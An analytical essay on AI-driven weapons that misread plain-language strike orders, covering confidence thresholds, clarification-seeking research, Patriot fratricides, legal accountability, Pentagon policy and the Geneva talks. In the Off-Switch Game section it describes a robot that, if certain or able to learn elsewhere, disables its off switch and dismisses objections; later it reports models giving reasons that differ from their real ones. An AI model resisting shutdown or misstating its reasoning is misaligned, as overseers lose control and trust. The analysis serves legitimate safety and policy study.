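A machine is well calibrated if its readings are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Testers can check this by comparing stated confidence with results, but high thresholds require many tests. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 1 percent, they need about 300 trials without an error, and to be as sure that it is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the developers retrained the model.

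The voice-controlled swarm in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* uses a version of the threshold rule. It executes a command if confidence is high, asks the operator to confirm if confidence is middling, and asks for a repeat if confidence is low. A language model assigns the score itself and deducts at least 0.1 if it had to correct a misheard word. The deduction is sensible, but the researchers chose the 0.1, so the score is not a measured probability of being right.

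In noisy conditions, the system wrongly executed critical commands, such as aborting a mission or landing, at a rate of 0.414. The rate fell to 0.153 when the researchers added rules for correcting misheard words, including the deduction. The tests used synthetic speech and unarmed tasks, but roughly one in seven is far too high for a weapon. The researchers' written policy is stricter and requires confirmation of every critical command, whatever the model's confidence. An army could require the same for strikes, which would make the operator's answer the main safeguard.

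### The off-switch game

A machine will ask only if its design makes asking worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this happens, using a robot designed to do what is best for a person but uncertain what that is. The robot moves first, and can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

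"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. A rational person stops the robot only when its action would do harm, which the robot also aims to avoid, so it loses nothing by being stopped. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. With just two possible outcomes, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of pB and (1 − p)C. The same two quantities determine whether a question is worth the delay, except that waiting has no penalty in this game.

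The advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the person wants, because it then has nothing to learn from being stopped. If it also thinks that the person may make mistakes, it does better to go ahead on its own. If a weapon built on this principle were wrongly certain about the caterer's truck, it would have no reason to ask, and it would treat any objection from the commander as a mistake.

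The proof also depends heavily on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is:

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the person judges well, but not when the robot is fairly sure and the person decides almost at random.

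*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal distribution and the model of human error typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the players can see everything that matters. That makes the game closer to war, where an operator may have to answer from a few seconds of blurred video.

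In the case of the two trucks, suppose the operator always approves a correct strike but also mistakenly approves a fraction e of wrong ones. Ignoring delay, asking is worth pB − (1 − p)eC, or about 0.66B − 34eB. If e is more than about 2 percent, this value is negative and asking is worse than holding fire.

Designers cannot solve overconfidence by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that, in their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from that person. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

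### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system that decides when a language model's uncertainty justifies a question. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model proposes up to four actions and labels them A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each letter a probability.

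KnowNo sets a cutoff for these probabilities using conformal prediction, a statistical method that bases the cutoff on past cases. The researchers collected 400 practice scenarios, labelled the correct option in each, and recorded the probability the model gave it. For a target success rate of 85 percent, they set the cutoff low enough for about 85 percent of the correct options to pass, with a small correction for the limited number of scenarios. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option above the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. With a cutoff of 0.2, for example, both blue trucks (0.66 and 0.34) would remain, so the machine would ask.

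The method works even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model gets a lower cutoff and asks more often. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, but KnowNo still reached its target by requesting more help. In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, the target was 75 percent. The robot succeeded in 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent without help, but it needed help at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials.

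The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the practice ones. That may be true in a household, but an enemy will try to create situations the weapon's developers have not prepared for. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out its chosen action, and that the person answers correctly. If a weapon's camera missed the second truck, for example, the text would leave it out, and the weapon would have no reason to ask which truck the operator meant.

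The promised success rate is also an average over all orders. Suppose 98 percent of orders are clear and a weapon gets all of them right, while 2 percent are ambiguous and it gets half of those wrong. It meets a 99 percent target, yet the ambiguous orders are the ones it most needs to ask about. The method also treats all errors alike, so misplacing a toy counts as much as destroying the wrong truck. Very high targets require more practice data, so the basic method needs at least 999 labelled scenarios for a 99.9 percent success rate. With fewer, it has to keep every option on the list, and the robot asks every time.

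### Whether current models notice and ask

KnowNo used a language model from 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 they often failed to detect ambiguous instructions.

The closest test to the problem of the two trucks used videos of rooms in ordinary homes. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to write questions for a robot about the videos. Of the 500 questions, 32.4 percent lacked information the robot would need. The researchers then assembled 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and the same number that it could answer. Some of the questions it should decline referred to an object that could be any of several, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with more than one white cabinet.

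Humans declined 91 percent of all the bad questions and 89 percent of those with several matching objects. The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 43 percent of all the bad questions but only 4.4 percent of those with several matches. GPT-5 declined 3.7 percent of the questions with several matches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined none, and no model declined more than 10.6 percent. The leading models in this test all now have successors, which may do better, but a developer should not assume that a model which describes a scene well will also notice when two objects fit the same description.

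When Wu and colleagues used prompts that encouraged one model to abstain, the share of bad questions it declined rose from 29 to 76 percent. But it also declined many good ones, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. Another system declined almost everything when given the most detailed prompt. Asking models to reason before answering did not consistently help.

Further training raised one model's score from 27 to 83 percent, but the score did not change when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. The model had learned which wordings tend to go with bad questions and was not using the images. That would not help with an order to destroy "the blue truck", because the same words are clear when there is one such truck and ambiguous when there are two.

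*CLARA* (2026) likewise finds that models which handle images and language overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless they are guided to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that would suit weapons. The test removes details such as colour from shopping instructions, or the object or container from household ones, and scores whether the software asks for clarification. A military tester could remove "blue" or "east of the airfield" from a strike order and score the weapon the same way.

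An agent that notices a gap in its instructions may still ask about it too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete instructions for office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 was on average 43 percent of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50 percent of the way through.

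In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the model asked. On one set of tasks, when the goal was unclear and the information came 10 percent of the way through, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78, almost as high as with complete instructions (0.80). It fell to 0.50 when the information came 30 percent of the way through, and to 0.39 at 70 percent, about the same as with no clarification. On a set of programming tasks, learning a missing limit helped even late in the task. That chance was 0.68 when the model learned the limit 90 percent of the way through, against 0.56 when it never did.

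The timing problem is similar in office work and combat, though office work is a weak guide to combat. A drone that needs to know whether to measure from the tower or the fence should ask before launch, because if it flies to the wrong field, it may not have enough battery left to reach the right one. But it may discover only on arrival that there are two blue trucks, so it also needs a way to ask then. A warning that mechanics are under the truck is worth sending as long as the drone can still turn away.

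The software around a model also affects the result. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapts 48 tasks so that their goals, context or limits are ambiguous or missing. It reports that the same change to the surrounding software can raise one model's success rate and lower another's. An army therefore needs to test the whole weapon, since a model that asks good questions in one company's product may not do so in another's.

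### When people approve the machine's mistake

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot's computer had misidentified the aircraft as a missile built to destroy air defence systems. The soldiers followed its recommendation and fired in what they thought was self-defence.

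Other safeguards had failed. Either the Tornado's transponder failed or the battery could not receive its identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace.

In another incident, a Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. According to a 2019 CNA report quoted by Brookings, the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The pilot died. In both cases the computer misidentified an aircraft rather than misreading an order, but they show that a person with the authority to refuse can still approve a machine's mistake.

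The crews had reason to expect missiles, because the army had deployed the batteries on the assumption that Iraq would launch heavy missile attacks. But a Pentagon advisory panel counted only nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie had passed one battery once, and the computer had mistaken one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised 41 false alarms. Even if it had also detected all nine real missiles, only 9 of its 50 alarms, or 18 percent, would have been real. A crew that knew the computer correctly identified 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft could easily have trusted an alarm that was probably false.

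The US Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Manual mode helps only if that person examines the evidence. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the army study the shootdowns, wrote in 2017 that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising automation. An operator who has watched a system make hundreds of correct decisions has little reason to study the next one closely.

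Recent evidence supports this. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion column, describes a study by researchers at the Wharton business school. When an AI assistant was wrong, users followed it about three-quarters of the time, and they reported more confidence in their answers even after being misled. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept the faulty advice. These were ordinary users, not trained soldiers, and a column is a weak source for an experiment. But if operators approved three-quarters of wrong strikes, asking them about the blue truck would be worth about −25B, which is better than firing without asking, at −33B, but far worse than holding fire.

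Gupta also discusses the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed 168 people. American investigators believe US forces were responsible. The military used Maven, an AI-supported targeting system, to suggest and prioritise targets, but it is unclear whether Maven nominated the school. The school had probably been on American target lists for years, and a preliminary review indicated an intelligence error about the location. The case is therefore better evidence that an old mistake can pass through a series of human approvals than that AI chose a wrong target.

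Faster software may leave people even less time to catch such mistakes. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such system. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander who gets a list of targets in seconds could use the time saved to check it, but someone has to keep the pressure to strike sooner from cutting that check short.

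An army could measure how well its operators check targets by planting wrong ones in exercises and counting how many they approve. If an operator rejected about 150 planted targets in a row, the army could be 95 percent sure that the operator would approve fewer than 2 percent of wrong targets, at least under exercise conditions. The operators would have to believe the targets were genuine, since people who know they are being tested look more carefully.

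### One operator and many questions

An operator who controls twenty drones may not have time to answer their questions properly, as an operator with only one might. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that giving each operator many vehicles instead of one frees commanders to think about strategy, and that autonomous systems can keep up constant pressure on an enemy when human crews would have to rest. Both are good reasons for armies to want such systems, but the first applies only if the vehicles rarely need attention.

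Suppose each of 20 drones asks one question every five minutes. The operator gets four questions a minute and has at most 15 seconds for each. If a careful answer takes 30 seconds, the operator can supervise at most 10 drones. With 20, the operator must leave half the questions unanswered or approve some without checking them properly.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* cites research showing that supervising several drones places heavy demands on an operator's eyes and attention. The system it describes uses speech partly to reduce those demands. The paper also cites a study of remote vehicle operators in which sound alerts improved decisions under light workloads but added stress and worsened spatial orientation under heavy ones. So a drone that asks its questions aloud could be most distracting during an attack, when those questions matter most.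 The researchers therefore measure how often their system asks for help, and warn that a system that almost never makes a dangerous mistake but constantly prompts the operator would be unusable.

Designers can reduce the number of questions by combining them. If an order doesn't make clear where ten drones should measure from, the orchestrator should send one question and pass the answer to all ten. But a mistaken answer would then take them all to the wrong field. Questions about whether to fire are harder to combine, because each drone may have a different truck and different bystanders in view.

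### When waiting costs lives

The firing threshold of 0.99 assumed that holding fire is worth 0. That is reasonable for a truck that the army can attack tomorrow, but not for a missile that will hit a barracks in 20 seconds. If the machine has identified the threat correctly and holds fire, people die. Let L be the cost of failing to stop a real threat. Firing is then better than holding fire when:

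p > C / (B + L + C)

If L is also 99B, the threshold drops from 0.99 to about 0.5. Asking may not help, because an operator who takes 25 seconds to answer has in effect chosen to hold fire. This is the best argument for letting some air defences fire automatically. Brookings notes that a human decision slows the response and makes an interceptor less likely to hit an incoming missile. It also notes that Patriot crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode.

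Even so, a deadly threat does not justify firing on every alarm. In the invented Patriot example, where only 18 percent of alarms were real, firing would have been right only if losing the battery and its crew was at least roughly four and a half times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. L has no agreed value, and an engineer who imagines a terrible enough attack can set it high enough to justify almost any threshold.

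Delaying an attack can also lead to deaths. If the blue truck is carrying shells to a gun battery that is firing on a village, it gets closer while the drone waits for an answer. A drone that transmits a question may also reveal its position. And an enemy who learns that drones hold fire when two trucks match the description could park a second blue truck beside every target. Commanders would then do better to give the drones details that are hard to copy than to lower the threshold for firing, because the second truck could just as easily belong to a civilian caterer.

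The case for firing quickly is much weaker when a drone is protecting only itself. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 CNA report, recommends "tactical patience", which means letting an uncrewed machine move closer to check whether a threat is real. If the pickup truck at Line Bravo is hostile, the army may lose a drone, and L is the price of a replacement, but L also includes soldiers' lives if any are asleep behind the line. Before the truck arrives, the drones need information on whether soldiers are there, because the order to hold position did not include it.

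## Who answers for a death caused by a misread order

Suppose a lieutenant operating a drone orders it to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield. The lieutenant means a lawful target, a truck full of shells near the eastern fence. The drone misreads the order by measuring from the control tower, and it destroys a caterer's truck, killing the caterer. A colonel decided to use these drones at the airfield, a company built the software, and the state bought it. All four contributed to the death, but none wanted it, and the law of war crimes depends heavily on what people wanted or knew.

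### What the lieutenant intended

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members of the court, but lawyers on both sides of the debate about autonomous weapons usually start from the court's definition of intent.

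The lieutenant did not intend the caterer's death in either sense. Under Article 32 of the statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. This mistake does, because someone who believes that a drone is flying to an ammunition truck does not intend to attack a caterer. On the usual reading, the mistake has to be honest but need not be reasonable. If the screen showed a circle around the control tower and the lieutenant approved the plan without looking, the lieutenant was careless but still did not intentionally attack a civilian.

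Knowing that the machine might misread an order is not necessarily enough to bring a lieutenant within Article 30. A lieutenant who knows that the model misreads one order in 1,000 is far from virtually certain that it will misread a particular order. Suppose instead that the lieutenant knows there are two blue trucks and that the machine has about a one-in-three chance of choosing the caterer's. Giving the order anyway is reckless, because the lieutenant knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, but a one-in-three chance is still not virtual certainty. The lieutenant would clearly come within Article 30 only if they knew that the software always measures from the tower and that the caterer was parked there.

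Other laws cover recklessness and negligence. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general tried for the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. The lieutenant who gambled on the two trucks could be guilty by that standard. National military law can go further. American service members, for example, can be charged with negligent homicide or dereliction of duty.

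Armies often handle mistaken killings without a trial. In April 2016 General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, announced that 16 service members had received administrative or disciplinary penalties for the attack on the hospital in Kunduz. None of them faced criminal charges. Investigators had found that some of the 16 broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Votel said the attack was not a war crime because the errors were unintentional and nobody involved knew that the building was a hospital.

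### What the colonel should have known

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, but the article applies only if the forces commit a crime. A colonel who ignored reports of misread orders was negligent about accidents, which the article does not cover. The lieutenant committed no crime, and the drone cannot commit one because it is not a person.

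Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses a related case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks and breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether command responsibility extends to the commander who approved the original formation as a target. The caterer's death is even harder to attribute to the colonel, because no one had approved the caterer's truck as part of any target.

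A prosecutor might try to use Article 30 against the colonel directly. A model that misreads one order in 1,000 is almost sure to misread at least one of 5,000, which looks like virtual certainty. But many misreadings kill nobody, and the colonel cannot tell which order will go wrong. An artillery commander who fires 5,000 shells can be equally sure that some will stray, and that knowledge alone does not make the commander guilty of attacking civilians. A court would probably ask what the colonel knew about this attack. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if the colonel had reports showing that the software had measured from the tower every time someone used that phrase at that airfield.

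The colonel and the lieutenant also have a duty to take precautions. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. This duty fits the misread order better than Article 30 does, because a breach depends mainly on what people did to avoid the mistake.

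A feasible precaution for the lieutenant might be to check the circle on the map or enter coordinates. The colonel might be able to find out how often the software misreads orders before using it near civilians. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. A lieutenant answering queries from 20 drones may have no time to check a map. Investigators should then ask why the colonel gave one person 20 drones. However, failing to take a precaution is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. It puts the state in breach of its obligations, and the army can discipline the individuals.

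### The company and the state

The company's engineers are even less likely to be guilty of a crime. To convict them as accomplices at the ICC, a prosecutor would normally have to show that someone else committed a crime and that the engineers helped in order to make it easier to commit. Engineers who hid bad test results might face fraud charges in their own country, but those who only failed to foresee the control tower would not.

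The caterer's family could try to sue the company, but they would probably lose in an American court. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the passengers sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because American law bars such suits over the military's combatant activities in wartime.

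The Pentagon has clearer rules for ordinary software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 holds development teams fully accountable for code they generate with AI. People must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The guidance probably does not treat a strike plan as code, even though Fury's plans consist partly of structured instructions that other software executes. If it did treat plans as code, someone would have to review every plan before a drone acted on it.

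The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, shifts some responsibility from companies to the government. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that discovers after delivery that its model measures from control towers can therefore report the flaw but needs the government's approval to fix it. If the Pentagon does nothing about the report and the caterer dies a month later, the company has a much stronger defence than the Pentagon.

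A state can be responsible for a death even when no individual is guilty. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct here is clearly attributable to the state because its soldier used its weapon, even though the weapon misread the order. The state breached its obligations if nobody took feasible precautions, but if everyone did, lawyers disagree about whether an honest, reasonable mistake that kills a civilian breaks the law.

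States sometimes pay without settling that question. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The caterer's family might also receive money without any finding of who was at fault.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers did not control what it would choose, the commander's orders did not determine its choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths. Davidovic's argument that an agent's choices can explain a strike better than any human judgement leads to a similar worry. News' *Why is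 the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office also raised concerns about accountability before the treaty conference in November 2026.

Defenders of existing law reply that people choose to buy, deploy and activate these weapons and remain responsible for doing so. In 2019 the states in the UN talks agreed by consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. That principle does not settle whether the lieutenant, the colonel or the company is to blame.

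Defenders can also point out that any gap in criminal intent existed long before autonomous weapons, because the law has never guaranteed a culprit for every civilian death. Suppose a sergeant flies the drone by remote control, hears the lieutenant's order, measures from the tower and kills the caterer. Nobody has committed a war crime in that case either, because the sergeant made an honest mistake.

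This reply is right about war crimes but leaves out a difference in how armies deal with negligence. Investigators can ask the sergeant why he or she measured from the tower and whether the caterer's sign was visible on the video, and they can punish the sergeant for carelessness. If a machine interprets the order, investigators have to look for carelessness in the test plan, the purchase and the decision to deploy. Dozens of people may have contributed, each with a reasonable excuse. Existing law still covers the state and its duty to take precautions, but an army that replaces the sergeant with software removes the person whose negligence would have been easiest to examine.

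The army may then put too much blame on the lieutenant, the nearest person left to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. A lieutenant who had 15 seconds to approve a plan could easily end up in this position.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is to blame. Such liability would help the victim's family and give armies a financial reason to reduce misreadings. It would not satisfy people who think someone should be punished for a wrongful killing.

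### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

According to a Department of Defense summary, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. It also requires the weapon to have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

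The directive's testing rule comes closest to addressing misread orders. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend. The strike on the caterer's truck fails that standard even if the software has no bugs. However, the rule includes no method for establishing what an operator intended, and ordinary tests do not record it.

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vaguer. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 replacement makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the lieutenant exercised enough judgment just by composing the order.

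The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of late November, there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Senator Ruben Gallego had questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops.

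The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It calls for "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Steerability helps only if the system has correctly understood the objectives its operator gave it. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable for protecting the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, but that provision would not protect a foreign caterer.

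Congress may write its own rules for autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would require that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and give people a way to intervene or stop an attack. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

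The House passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress had not passed a final bill by 17 November.

Even the Pentagon's existing guidelines are unevenly applied. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Four of ten officials working on ten military AI projects said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Turse's *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (2026) reports that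 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. This would expose misreadings that a test range misses, but a civilian might be harmed in the process.

### Carrying out intentions or keeping control

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that the main issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, expressed a similar view in 2026, saying that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

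On this view, plain-language orders are acceptable if the machine interprets them well enough. A drone that reliably understood the lieutenant could attack the truck by the fence without showing it to anyone first. Such a drone may well protect civilians better than a tired human who approves everything. But the army would need good evidence of how often the machine misreads orders, and a lieutenant who never thought about where to measure from may have had no definite intention. A machine that understood perfectly would also carry out the lieutenant's intention whether or not it was lawful.

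Many campaigners instead demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban both weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and autonomous weapons that target people, according to A News. The ban on weapons that target people would not have saved the caterer, because the lieutenant ordered an attack on a truck.

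Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. A strict version would require the lieutenant to see and approve the particular truck and to be able to stop the drone until shortly before impact. A spoken or written order could then start a search but could not authorise a strike by itself. A looser version might allow the strike if the lieutenant had set a small enough area and a short enough time limit. The strict version gives the lieutenant a chance to notice the caterer's truck, but it would do little to prevent a mistake if he or she approved the target as readily as Patriot crews approved their computer's mistakes.

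An army could satisfy both sides by having the lieutenant confirm the truck's picture and its position on a map. The two sides would disagree more when the radio is jammed. If the machine calculates that its reading of the order is very likely correct, the American position could allow it to continue within the directive's limits, while strict human control would require it to stop.

### The talks in Geneva

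States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding.

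The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

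Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

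The accounts of the conference mention no provision on how a weapon should interpret its orders. The experts' draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which could cover misread orders but does not mention them. Their 2023 report recommended that, when necessary, states limit the types of target a weapon can attack, limit the duration, area and scale of its use, and train its operators. Such limits would reduce the harm from a misreading but might not have saved the caterer.

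The experts could add a short provision during the next two years. It might require a weapon that accepts orders in words to show the operator its interpretation before using force, and to record that interpretation. States that oppose a binding treaty might still accept the provision, because it would help their own commanders get what they intended.

### What a log can prove

After the caterer's death, investigators need to know what the lieutenant said, how the machine interpreted it, what appeared on the screen and what the lieutenant approved. If the system recorded all four with the time of each, the log could direct them to the right person:

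| What the log shows | What investigators should examine first |
|---|---|
| The plan measured from the fence, but the drone flew to the tower | The software and navigation equipment |
| The plan measured from the tower, the map showed this, and the lieutenant approved it | The lieutenant's care, and the workload the colonel set |
| The plan measured from the tower, but the screen repeated only the lieutenant's words | The design of the screen, and the officials who accepted it |
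| The software had made the same misreading before | Whoever received the earlier reports |

The Senate committee's bill would require weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could reveal misreadings that recur across units, but only if units reported even those that harmed nobody and included the original wording of the order.

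The data tapes from the Vincennes proved that the Airbus was climbing, but they did not show what the crew had told the captain about it. A weapon's log therefore needs to include the operator's screen and radio conversations as well as the machine's data.

A log cannot show which truck the lieutenant meant unless he or she marked it on a map before giving the order. Approval of the plan proves only that the lieutenant pressed a button. The log should also record how long the plan was on the screen and how many other questions were waiting, or the army may use the approval to put all the blame on the lieutenant.

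Investigators should be careful with the language model's explanations. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for instance by making "A" the correct option in every example. The models often followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their answers. So "measured from tower because the operator usually does" might not be the real reason for the plan. The plan's coordinates are more reliable evidence of what the machine was going to do. Investigators also need a stored copy of the exact model version and its settings, so that they can give it the same order many times and see how often it measures from the tower.

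An attack drone may destroy its own records when it hits the target, so the orchestrator should keep a copy of everything sent before launch. If jamming keeps the drone from transmitting in flight, the last part of the record may be lost. That loss matters less if the misreading was already in the plan than if it happened near the target.

The army that might be at fault usually controls the log and can classify it. Giving a time-stamped copy to an independent military prosecutor or inspector would make the log harder to alter, though the public might still never see it. Investigators could release the order, the plan and the approval without revealing how the software works. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military published only a redacted version of its investigation report, and Doctors Without Borders was still asking how the Afghan forces had described the target.
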